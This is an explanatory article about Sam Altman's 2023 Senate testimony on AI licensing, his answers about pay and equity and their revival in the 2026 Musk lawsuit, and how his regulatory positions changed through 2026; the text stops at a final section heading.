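# Sam Altman's "I love my current job" answer at the 2023 Senate hearing on AI

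## The hearing of 16 May 2023 and what was said

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee and urged Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. "I love my current job," Altman replied. He then offered to recommend other people and, when Kennedy asked about money, said he had no equity in OpenAI. The exchange takes up fewer than twenty lines of the official record. Several journalists later reworded the question so that Kennedy seemed to ask whether Altman wanted the job.

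OpenAI was founded in 2015 but became famous only when it released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, in late 2022. In *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that by the day of the hearing, early alarm about students cheating on homework had widened into fears about misinformation, copyright and jobs. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the company. In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and a group of AI experts responded with an open letter calling for a six-month pause on more powerful systems. O'Brien saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules, though European lawmakers were already doing so.

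The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing. Its chair was Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and its senior Republican was Josh Hawley of Missouri. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), opens with Blumenthal playing a recording of a statement that ChatGPT had written, read in a voice that software had cloned from his speeches. He called the hearing the first in a series meant to write the rules for AI, and said Congress had missed its chance to do the same for social media.

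Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had also founded AI companies. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Marcus, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, told the senators that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us." In his opening statement, Altman was more open to regulation than technology executives usually are before senators. He said that government intervention would be critical and that the United States might consider licensing and testing requirements for AI models "above a threshold of capabilities".

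Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, took up the licensing idea before Kennedy's turn. He pointed out that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses them. Altman and Marcus agreed with him that AI needed an agency too. Montgomery did not, and Graham told her he could not understand why.

### Kennedy's request for plain English

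Kennedy began by asking the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand artificial intelligence, that this may not stop Congress from "plunging in with enthusiasm" and regulating in a way that hurts the technology, and that there is probably a "berserk wing" of the AI community that could, on purpose or by accident, use AI to kill everyone. On those assumptions, he asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would bring in if they were "queen or king for a day".

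Montgomery went first. When she spoke of transparency and governance, Kennedy interrupted to ask what she meant by transparency, who would do the governing, and which rules she had in mind. He eventually summarized her position as a law that would permit some uses of AI and forbid others. Montgomery answered that Congress needed to define the highest-risk uses, and added that companies should have to assess the impact of their systems and protect the data they train them on.

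Kennedy warned Marcus not to "just use concepts". Marcus proposed a safety review before any wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and public funding for research into safer AI. Kennedy called the safety review a good idea but said he was not sure he agreed with it. He cut Marcus off during the funding proposal because he wanted to hear from Altman.

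Altman, like Marcus, gave a numbered list:

1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", could take the licence away, and would make sure that companies met safety standards.
2. The government would set those standards, with a focus on dangerous capabilities, and a model would have to pass specific tests before release. Altman's example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's control.
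3. Independent experts, belonging neither to the company nor to the agency, would audit whether a model met the standards.

A licensing agency would be a government body that grants companies permission to build or release AI systems above a set level, and can withdraw it. No American agency had this power in 2023. OpenAI had decided for itself when GPT-4 was ready, after what Altman described to the senators as more than six months of testing. Under his proposal, the company would have needed a licence first, and the threat of losing it would have given the company a reason to comply with the tests and audits. Graham had earlier asked whether the prospect of being "taken out of business" would give a company an incentive to behave well. Altman said an agency should clearly have the power to put a company out of business.

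Altman and Marcus largely agreed that an agency was needed, but their proposals would have covered different products. Marcus worried about products with a wide reach, such as anything a company introduced to 100 million people. Altman wanted to require a licence for models above a certain level of ability, whatever the size of their audience. The scope of his proposal therefore depends on that level, and he gave Kennedy no figure for it.

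He was a little more forthcoming with the next questioner, Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, who said she could not imagine a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast field. Altman told her that he meant licensing for when AI approached artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. He did not mean it for what models could do at the time, which implied that his own company's existing product would not need a licence.

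Five weeks later he put the idea in writing. Senators may send witnesses further questions after a hearing, and the committee prints the answers. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future models that will probably outperform the ones "previously shown to be safe". Because that wording ties the threshold to models that have already passed, the threshold would rise as the technology improved. He compared the scheme to the licences that governments require in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and suggested that licence holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt strong security. He conceded that two large questions remained open: how to define the models precisely, and how to avoid burdening smaller firms.

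### The exchange

Kennedy did not dispute anything on Altman's list. He asked Altman to send him "that information", apparently the longer list of dangerous capabilities Altman had just offered Kennedy's office, and Altman agreed. Kennedy then asked, "Would you be qualified, if we promulgated those rules, to administer those rules?"

"I love my current job," Altman said. The transcript has "[Laughter.]" on the next line, without any indication of who laughed.

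Kennedy asked again, repeating the word "qualified": "Are there people out there that would be qualified?" Altman said, "We'd be happy to send you recommendations for people out there, yes." Kennedy said okay and asked whether Altman made a lot of money, and Altman said he had no equity. Kennedy found that interesting and told Altman he needed a lawyer. Altman seems not to have caught it, because he asked, "I need a what?" Kennedy repeated the advice, adding "or an agent." Altman answered, "I'm doing this because I love it." Kennedy then thanked the chairman and ended his turn.

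Altman never said whether he would be qualified. He addressed whether he would want the work, which Kennedy had not asked. Kennedy had not offered him a job either. The rules in the question were hypothetical, and the agency did not exist. Even if it had, a single senator could not have filled the post, because the president nominates the heads of federal agencies and the full Senate votes on them.

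### How journalists retold it

Fox News (2023) opened its report with Altman telling the Senate he was not interested in becoming the government's top AI regulator. A photo caption below described Kennedy as pressing him on whether he "would want to" administer new rules. The report later quoted Kennedy's actual question in full, so readers could have noticed the difference. It also described Altman as "adding" that he would send recommendations, as if he had volunteered them, and left out the question from Kennedy that prompted the offer.

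The Verge reported that Kennedy had asked if Altman would be interested in working at any agency Congress created, in an article carried by the site Techyes as *Congress hates Big Tech — but it still seems optimistic about AI*. Gizmodo's *Congress gives Sam Altman a big kiss* described the job as "running a new agency" and attributed the question to Congress in general. Another Gizmodo article attributed it to one senator, but also described it as a question about interest in leading the regulator. WNYC Studios' *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark* is closer to the transcript. Its host, Brooke Gladstone, says Kennedy asked if Altman himself might oversee a federal regulator, which keeps the idea of administering the rules but leaves out whether he was qualified to do so.

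These changes are small, and Altman's answer probably explains most of them, since someone who hears "I love my current job" will naturally suppose that he was asked whether he wanted another one. But the altered question suggests that the senator had more or less made up his mind in Altman's favour, whereas a senator who asks whether a witness is competent to run something may be sceptical, curious or just filling time. Gizmodo used the line as a sign of how thoroughly Altman had charmed Congress. The transcript is the better source for what Kennedy said.

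### Whether Altman sent any names

In the exchange, Altman promised to send Kennedy information about tests and recommendations of people who might run an agency. Kennedy followed up on the tests, but not the people, in his three written questions to Altman, which the Senate Judiciary Committee printed at page 88 of the record, with the answers at page 95. He first asked what Congress should consider when it writes AI legislation. He then asked for a list of the "dangerous capabilities evaluations" OpenAI uses and a specific list of tests that a model has to pass before release. The last two questions follow Altman's spoken testimony almost phrase for phrase, so Kennedy or his staff had evidently gone back to what he said.

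Altman named nobody in his reply of 22 June 2023. He may have sent suggestions to Kennedy's office privately, but no such list appears to have become public, and neither man seems to have mentioned one since. The evidence shows at most that Altman made the offer and Kennedy did not take it up in the one set of follow-up questions the committee published.

Altman's reply about the tests was not quite the list Kennedy had asked for. He enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, which describes the risks OpenAI looked for in the model, what it found and what it did about them. Instead of listing tests a model must pass, he described a procedure in which a safety board reviews models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, but not those comparable to models already on the market. Sometimes OpenAI sets a numerical target, such as the share of requests in a risky category that the model must refuse.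 At other times, its staff judge whether their understanding of the risks has "converged" to a stable point. Altman called all this a snapshot of a process under constant refinement. The process was much looser than the fixed tests and percentage scores he had recommended to Kennedy as law, though it may have been a reasonable way to run a company in 2023.

### What Kennedy may have meant

Kennedy appears never to have explained his question in public, which leaves the transcript and the mood of the room.

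Kennedy's question reads as serious, and he followed it with another serious question on the same subject. People laughed at Altman's answer, not at the question. It could still have been a joke, since Kennedy had been performing for the audience from his first sentence.

The main evidence that Kennedy meant his question as a compliment is how the other senators behaved. Axios (2023) noted that both parties usually grill technology executives, but that this time the senators were welcoming Altman as an entrepreneur who kept the country competitive. O'Brien reported that Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before and that several came away impressed. Kennedy may well have been being courteous when he asked whether Altman could run the system he had just designed. However, Kennedy had not praised Altman's proposals, and the only idea he called good, with some hedging, was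 Marcus's safety review.

A plainer reading fits the words better: both of Kennedy's questions were about where the government would find expertise in AI. His first hypothesis was that many members of Congress do not understand AI. If that is true, and Congress writes rules anyway, somebody who does understand it has to administer them, and Altman was a possible candidate. When Altman avoided the question, Kennedy asked whether anyone else would be suitable. The weakness of this reading is that Kennedy then dropped the subject. He could have asked for the names in writing and did not, so the staffing of a future agency cannot have mattered very much to him.

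The remaining possibility is that Kennedy was testing Altman's motives, to see whether he wanted to run the regulator he was calling for. Nothing in the question requires this reading, and Kennedy never asked what OpenAI stood to gain from a licensing scheme. The best evidence for it is that he next asked how much money Altman made.

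## Altman's answer about pay and equity, and its return in court in 2026

After asking who would be qualified to run a regulator, Kennedy asked Altman, "You make a lot of money, do you?" "No," Altman answered. "I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." He was under oath, since the Senate Judiciary Committee swears in its witnesses. In May 2026, a lawyer for Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was suing it, confronted Altman with that answer in a federal court in Oakland, California. Altman confirmed that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the firm he used to run.

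### Direct equity and an indirect interest

Equity is ownership of a company, usually in the form of shares. A direct holder has the shares in their own name. An investor in a venture fund holds them indirectly. The fund's managers use investors' money to buy shares in young companies. The fund owns those shares, and each investor owns part of the fund. The investor normally has no vote in the companies and no say over when the fund sells, but still gains when a company's value rises.

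Y Combinator gives early-stage startups money and advice in return for shares. Altman was its president from 2014 to 2019. Blumenthal mentioned this when he introduced Altman at the hearing, but nobody told the senators that Y Combinator had invested in OpenAI or that Altman had a share in the investment.

The value of that share is unclear. *Y Combinator's Stake in OpenAI (0.6%?)* (2026), a blog post that circulated as ai-news-9hr's, cites an unnamed source who put Y Combinator's holding at about 0.6% of OpenAI, or more than $5 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation. Altman would be entitled to only part of that, and the size of his part is not public. In June 2023, when investors valued OpenAI at $27 billion, a 0.6% holding would have been worth about $160 million. If Altman's part was 1% of the holding, a figure chosen only for illustration, it was worth about $1.6 million then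 and about $50 million by 2026.

### What Altman disclosed, and when

Altman spoke publicly about the Y Combinator interest long before the trial. On 22 June 2023, five weeks after the hearing, he told a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco that he had "enough money" and did not mind having no stake in OpenAI. In *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, Robison (2023) reported that Altman stood to gain only an "immaterial" amount through Y Combinator. Robison explained that Altman had originally gone without equity so that most of OpenAI's board would remain independent of the company.

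Robison's wording suggests that Altman had given the New York Times the same account in March. If so, the interest was already public when he testified, although a senator would have had to come across it in a newspaper. Altman's written replies to the senators are dated the same day as the conference. Kennedy did not ask about money in his written questions, so nothing prompted Altman to add to his spoken answer, though he could have.

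OpenAI's website also carried a statement about the interest, though it is unclear when the statement first appeared. Rude Vulture, a little-known site that covered the trial, quoted a witness who said it had been there "for as long as I can remember" but could not recall when the board first learned of the stake. By June 2026 the statement was gone from OpenAI's *Our structure* page, which lists the company's ownership as 26% for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees, former employees and other investors. The page has no separate entry for Altman.

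Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman, made the first prominent accusation. In a December 2023 passage reproduced by ai-news-9hr, he called the no-equity answer "only half the truth" and guessed that the interest might be worth tens of millions of dollars. He argued that Altman must have known about it because he had led both OpenAI and Y Combinator. That seems right, since Y Combinator's research arm helped fund OpenAI at the start, while Altman was Y Combinator's president.

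Later disclosures complicated Altman's original statement but did not make it false. In September 2024, as OpenAI planned a restructuring, *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported his denial that he would soon receive a large holding. That December, he disclosed that he had once had another indirect stake, through a fund at the venture capital firm Sequoia. A former stake does not contradict a statement in the present tense, but if he still held it when he testified on 16 May 2023, he left out that stake as well as his Y Combinator interest.

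When he testified, Altman also legally controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other AI companies. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI Startup Fund*, the fund started in late 2021 with $175 million from Microsoft and others, and OpenAI described Altman's ownership as a temporary arrangement to get it running quickly. The arrangement lasted until 2024. Owning the fund did not give him equity in OpenAI. According to testimony quoted by Rude Vulture, some OpenAI directors learned of his ownership only after one of them, Adam D'Angelo, began asking how the fund worked.

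### The cross-examination of 12 May 2026

Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. He wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. Altman's honesty was central to Musk's case, and Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, began cross-examining Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. Molo then brought up former colleagues who had testified that Altman misled them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo also challenged the Senate answer because Altman had not told the senators about his indirect interest.

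Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that Altman confirmed the Y Combinator interest. The fullest account of his defence is AIChief's *Sam Altman*, a rewrite of a TechCrunch court report. In that account, Altman conceded that he had not mentioned the interest to the Senate, but said people understand what it means to be a passive owner of many venture funds. Molo asked whether he had taken Kennedy for a very sophisticated investor. The exact words are uncertain. Bloomberg quoted Altman's reply to Molo's opening question as "I believe so", while The Mendocino Voice quoted it as "I think so".

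Molo's retort was probably unfair to Kennedy, who had been Louisiana's state treasurer for 17 years and must have known how an investment fund works. The bigger problem with Altman's defence is that someone can know how venture funds work without knowing which funds a witness has money in, or that one of them owns part of the witness's company.

Some coverage overstated what the testimony revealed. A Mashable article, reposted as iwirednews' *Memes on his phone! Sam Altmans trial testimony takes a turn* (2026), described Altman as admitting the Y Combinator interest for the first time, which Robison's 2023 report disproves. Tech Brew wrote that Altman had denied having an equity stake when "it now appears" he had one, without distinguishing shares from an interest in a fund. Altman's lawyers complained in a legal brief that Molo had paraded "unsubstantiated allegations", but the Y Combinator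 interest was not one of these, since Altman had just confirmed it.

The jury rejected Musk's suit the following week (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The Senate answer probably had little to do with the outcome. Molo had used it to attack Altman's credibility, but the coverage collected in The Mendocino Voice's *Musk v. Altman* suggests that the case depended on whether Musk had waited too long to sue. If so, the jurors did not need to decide whether Altman had misled a senator, and their verdict does not clear him of doing so.

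### Altman's stakes in companies that dealt with OpenAI

The same cross-examination revealed investments worth much more than anything Altman is likely to have had through Y Combinator. Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gave the value of his main holdings at the end of 2025, and GeekWire reported the size of the Reddit deal.

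| Company | Business | Altman's stake at end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Nuclear fusion | $1.7 billion | 2024 agreement on future power supply; another agreement in March 2026 |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million | Commercial deal |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | Commercial deal |
| Cerebras | Computer chips | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
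| Reddit | Social media | Sold by then; over $600 million on its first day of trading in 2024 | $200 million data deal in May 2024 |

The most important holding is Helion, a fusion company that Altman has chaired since 2015 and in which he invested $375 million in 2021. He confirmed in court that he owned about a third of it. Helion has no revenue and has not yet shown that fusion can produce power commercially, so its value depends heavily on what investors and future customers expect of it. A supply agreement with a customer like OpenAI could raise those expectations long before Helion delivers any electricity.

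Altman replied that he had disclosed his conflicts and recused himself. Asked what he had recused himself from in Helion's case, he told the court that it was "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. The recusal did not cover all the earlier steps. According to Reuters, Altman testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal. He also took part in the Reddit negotiations. He said that the board had asked him to because he knew the background best, that other people were in the room, and that the board had to approve the final terms.

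James Comer (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, also asked about these holdings. On 8 May, four days before Altman took the stand, Comer wrote to him about possible conflicts of interest, wanting to know whether executives were using charitable money to inflate the value of companies they partly owned. His letter cited a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times the company's previous valuation. A third of Helion would then have been worth over $11 billion on paper. Comer asked for a briefing by 22 May, along with OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies and the records of the audit committee that reviews such conflicts. He did not mention the Senate testimony.

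On the day Altman testified, ten Republican state attorneys general, including the one from Kennedy's home state of Louisiana, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to scrutinize OpenAI's documents before the company sold shares to the public. They wrote that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions", and the SEC declined to comment. In June, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Companies listed in the United States must disclose significant transactions in which their executives have a direct or indirect material interest, so a listing would put many of these dealings on the public record.

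The recusal Altman described left him free to propose and recommend a deal with a company he partly owned. But none of this shows that OpenAI overpaid or that he broke a rule. OpenAI has never bought power from Helion, and his Cerebras stake is tiny compared with the $10 billion deal.

### What the Senate answer left out

Altman's statement "I have no equity in OpenAI" was literally true, as far as anyone has shown. Reuters still reported in 2026 that he held no equity directly, and most people would take "equity" to mean shares of one's own. A perjury charge based on the statement would fail. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads, because the questioner is responsible for following up, which Kennedy did by asking "Really?"

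The answer was misleading all the same. Kennedy had asked about money in general, and Altman answered only about his pay and his shares in one company. Kennedy told him to find a lawyer or an agent, evidently thinking he was getting a bad deal. By then Altman had put $375 million into Helion and asked OpenAI's board to look at working with it. He was also raising money for new investments that year. Mathews (2023) reported in *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* that the university had backed a new venture fund of his.

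Altman's best excuse is that he was answering an offhand question in the last seconds of a senator's turn, and nobody expects a witness to list his investments. The Y Combinator interest was also probably small compared with the rest of his fortune. Even so, he could have mentioned it in one more clause, as he did in other settings.

A senator seriously considering Altman as a regulator would have wanted to know about both kinds of holding, especially the Helion stake. The Y Combinator interest gave him a modest reason to favour OpenAI, but his job already gave him one, and he would have had to leave that job to become a regulator. He could have kept his stake in Helion, and rules that slowed the building of large AI systems could have reduced demand for the electricity Helion hoped to supply.

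### What federal law would have required

If the president had nominated Altman to run an agency, much of this would have become public without a senator having to ask. Nominees who need Senate confirmation file a public financial report. They generally have to list the companies owned by any private venture fund they have invested in, so Altman's report would have included OpenAI.

The main conflict-of-interest rule, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, is a criminal statute that bars executive-branch officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if they know it will directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer. A particular matter can be a decision about one company or a rule for a small, identifiable group of companies, which would include licensing rules for the few developers of the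 most capable AI models. The statute also applies to interests held through a fund. There are exemptions for diversified mutual funds and for small amounts of publicly traded stock, but neither covers a venture fund's stake in a private AI company.

An official can comply by recusing himself, but the head of an AI licensing agency who stayed out of every matter affecting OpenAI would have had little left to do. Altman would have had to resign from OpenAI and probably sell the Y Combinator interest. The government can let officials defer the capital gains tax on such a sale. The official who appointed him could instead have granted a written waiver if the interest was too small to be likely to affect his work, and an "immaterial" interest might have qualified in 2023.

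Helion is a harder case, because AI rules affect a power company less directly than an AI developer. Section 208 might not have required Altman to sell his third of Helion, at least until it had an agreement to supply a company he regulated. But the statute is much stricter than the recusal he described in court, because it covers recommendations and advice as well as final decisions. Altman urged OpenAI's board to work with Helion while he owned a third of it. A federal official with that stake could not lawfully have urged an agency to work with Helion without a waiver.

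## What became of the proposed licensing agency

Congress never created the licensing agency, and Altman stopped asking for it. In May 2025 he told a Senate committee that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous". In June 2026 he urged Congress not to require developers to get government permission before releasing a model.

### The threshold and the exemptions

Later in the 2023 hearing, Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, told Altman that any law would have to define what it covered and asked him to "take a stab at it". Altman described two possible thresholds, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

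The easier threshold would use compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The law would set a figure, and any developer that exceeded it would need a licence. Altman said the figure would have to change over time and would come down as researchers found more efficient algorithms.

Altman preferred a threshold based on capability, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. The law would list abilities, and a model that had them would need a licence. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested the ability to influence a person's beliefs or behaviour and to help create new biological agents.

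Altman did not discuss the weaknesses of either threshold, compute or capability. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts, so a government can step in before the model exists. But the developer often cannot tell what the model will be able to do until training is over, which is too late to require a licence to build it. Persuasion is also an odd threshold, since GPT-4 could already write a persuasive letter and Altman did not want to license existing models.

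Altman wanted lighter rules below the threshold so that startups, individual researchers and open-source projects, which let anyone download their models, could continue their work. He told Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, that regulators should put pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He also admitted that someone could cause great harm with a smaller model, so the lighter rules would have carried some risk.

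Six days after the hearing, Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) on the company's website. They thought AI could conceivably outperform experts in most fields within ten years. For projects above a threshold of capability or compute, they expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether the systems met safety standards and restrict their release. Companies could adopt some of the requirements voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make them law.

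Altman had also mentioned the nuclear agency to the senators, and argued that American control over the supply of advanced chips gave the United States the leverage to set international standards. The post was more explicit than his testimony about what to exempt. It called for letting companies and open-source projects build models below a significant level of capability without licences or audits.

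### Who wanted an agency in 2023

Graham wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", which he said should be easy to create. Welch had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and "absolutely" had to have an agency. He compared the moment to when Congress set up one commission to control the railroads and another to police Wall Street. Two days after the hearing, he and Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, reintroduced their bill for a federal commission to regulate digital platforms.

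Marcus went further than Altman and asked for a Cabinet-level organization. He thought the risks were too many and the technology was moving too fast for existing agencies to divide the work. In the safety review he had proposed to Kennedy, developers would have to convince outside scientists that a product's benefits outweighed its harms.

IBM's Christina Montgomery argued that existing regulators already had authority over AI in their own fields. She said a bank that discriminated in lending was responsible whether a person or a program had made the decision. She also worried that waiting for a new agency would delay action on harms already happening. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed.

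Montgomery was less opposed to Altman's plan than her clash with Graham suggests. She told Graham that some AI tools should "potentially" need a licence. When Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized, nimble agency, she said, "Oh, absolutely."

The two senators who ran the hearing had more doubts. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" any agency without enough money and scientific expertise. Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and suggested letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead.

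### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework and later bills

Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing body four months after the hearing. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, a one-page outline dated 8 September 2023, would have required a licence for sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and for AI in high-risk uses such as facial recognition. An independent body would have issued the licences and audited the applicants. Licence holders would have had to test models before release, manage risks and report harmful incidents.

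The framework covered more than Altman had wanted. It named GPT-4, the model he had hoped to leave out, and would have required licenses for some uses of AI as well as for models. It also included Hawley's idea of letting people harmed by AI sue.

The outline briefly addressed the problem raised by Kennedy's question. It called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff, to prevent regulatory capture and limit the revolving door between the agency and the industry. It did not specify the rules, so it left open whether someone like Altman could have run the agency after selling his investments.

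Blumenthal and Hawley never turned the outline into a law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 took up part of Altman's idea. Developers above a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to report their plans and safety test results to the government, but they did not need its permission. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Two later bills came closer to licensing. In December 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, but it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers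 to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A company that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. The bill has not become law.

### What Altman called "disastrous"

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened by attacking Biden's approach to AI and said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported rules of that kind. Altman said Cruz's speech had inspired him, then departed from his prepared remarks to tell a story about growing up with the internet in St. Louis.

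The Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), gives the full exchange. Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

Altman was therefore answering a loaded question. He did not point out that someone could reject a heavy-handed process and still want a narrow licence for a handful of models, and he never mentioned his own licensing proposal in his spoken testimony. Most of his explanation was that AI depends on computing infrastructure, algorithms and data, and that if American rules restricted any of these too much, people would choose another country's products. He did not explain why a safety review of the most capable models would have that effect.

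Cruz's examples were also misleading. He described California's bill SB 1047 as an overwhelmingly defeated attempt to create a "DMV for AI model registration", but the state legislature passed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have required safety plans and outside audits for the most expensive models, but no licence. OpenAI had opposed it, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce their risks, but they do not need a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

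Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, spoke next and said that nobody on his side was proposing European-style preapproval. He asked whether self-regulation was enough. "No," Altman said. "I think some policy is good." He added that policy could easily go too far, and that he had become more afraid of this as he "learned more about how the world works".

Altman was also cautious about federal standards. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the four witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set them. The other three said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He later explained that he was nervous about standards coming too early but did not object to a government body adopting them once the industry had worked out what they should be. In his written answers he was more supportive, suggesting that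 NIST could help develop ways of measuring what models can do and reconcile different countries' rules.

Altman was firmest about state laws. He told Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, that complying with 50 different sets of rules would slow OpenAI down, and he asked for a single "light touch" federal framework. When Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year "learning period" during which states could not pass comprehensive AI laws, Altman said he was not sure what that meant but that one federal approach sounded great. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a version of this moratorium on state laws from a budget bill.

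### Government testing without a veto

In April 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, disclosed that its new Mythos model was unusually good at finding security gaps in computer systems. The Trump administration became much more interested in testing models before release. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that invited companies to submit their most advanced models for government review.

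The review is voluntary. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, the government would have access to a new model for at most 30 days before its release. The order gave officials 60 days to design the process and develop classified tests of whether a model was advanced enough to need review. It did not specify which agencies would review models or what they would look for.

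Altman was in Washington the next day for meetings at the White House and with members of Congress, including Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited people familiar with his message, who said he was asking Congress to reject any requirement for pre-release approval. He instead wanted lawmakers to give the Commerce Department more money for testing and to hire scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Under this plan, the government could find out that a model was dangerous but could not stop its release.

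OpenAI published its own blueprint for regulating advanced models on the same day. Claims Journal reported that the company wanted a larger role for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. The company also wanted the government to be more open about the results of its evaluations, and it asked for more oversight of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. A review just before release would come too late for that, because the risk arises during development.

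The debate then moved from releases to the pace of development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei opposed a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposed legislation that would require leading developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government would be able to block a risky training run, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

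Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture. The plan is closer to what Altman proposed to Kennedy in 2023 than to what Altman was asking for in June 2026, because it and the 2023 proposal would both let the government stop a company from going ahead. Altman also told Hawley in 2023 that models should have to meet safety standards before training. He backed Amodei's general call in September, but Amodei did not publish the details until two months later, so Altman's support does not show that he now accepts a government veto.

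### Altman's positions compared

The table compares what Altman told the two Senate committees with what he and OpenAI asked for in June 2026.

| | May 2023 | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Required above a threshold; the agency could withdraw it | Not proposed; prior approval "disastrous" | Opposed to required pre-release approval |
| Tests | Government standards that a model must pass before release | Industry works out the standards first; government may adopt them later | More money and staff for government testing |
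| Audits | Compulsory, by independent experts | Outside testing a "critical part" of OpenAI's own process | More openness about the results of government evaluations |
| Who decides on release | The agency | The company, under "light touch" federal rules | The company, after a voluntary review |

The biggest change is in who decides whether a model can be released. Altman has always said that outsiders should test powerful models, and by 2026 he wanted the government to do more of this testing. Under his 2023 proposal, though, a company whose model failed the tests could not have released it. In 2025 John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked him only about voluntary evaluations, and Altman praised them without suggesting that they should be compulsory.

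### Why he changed his position

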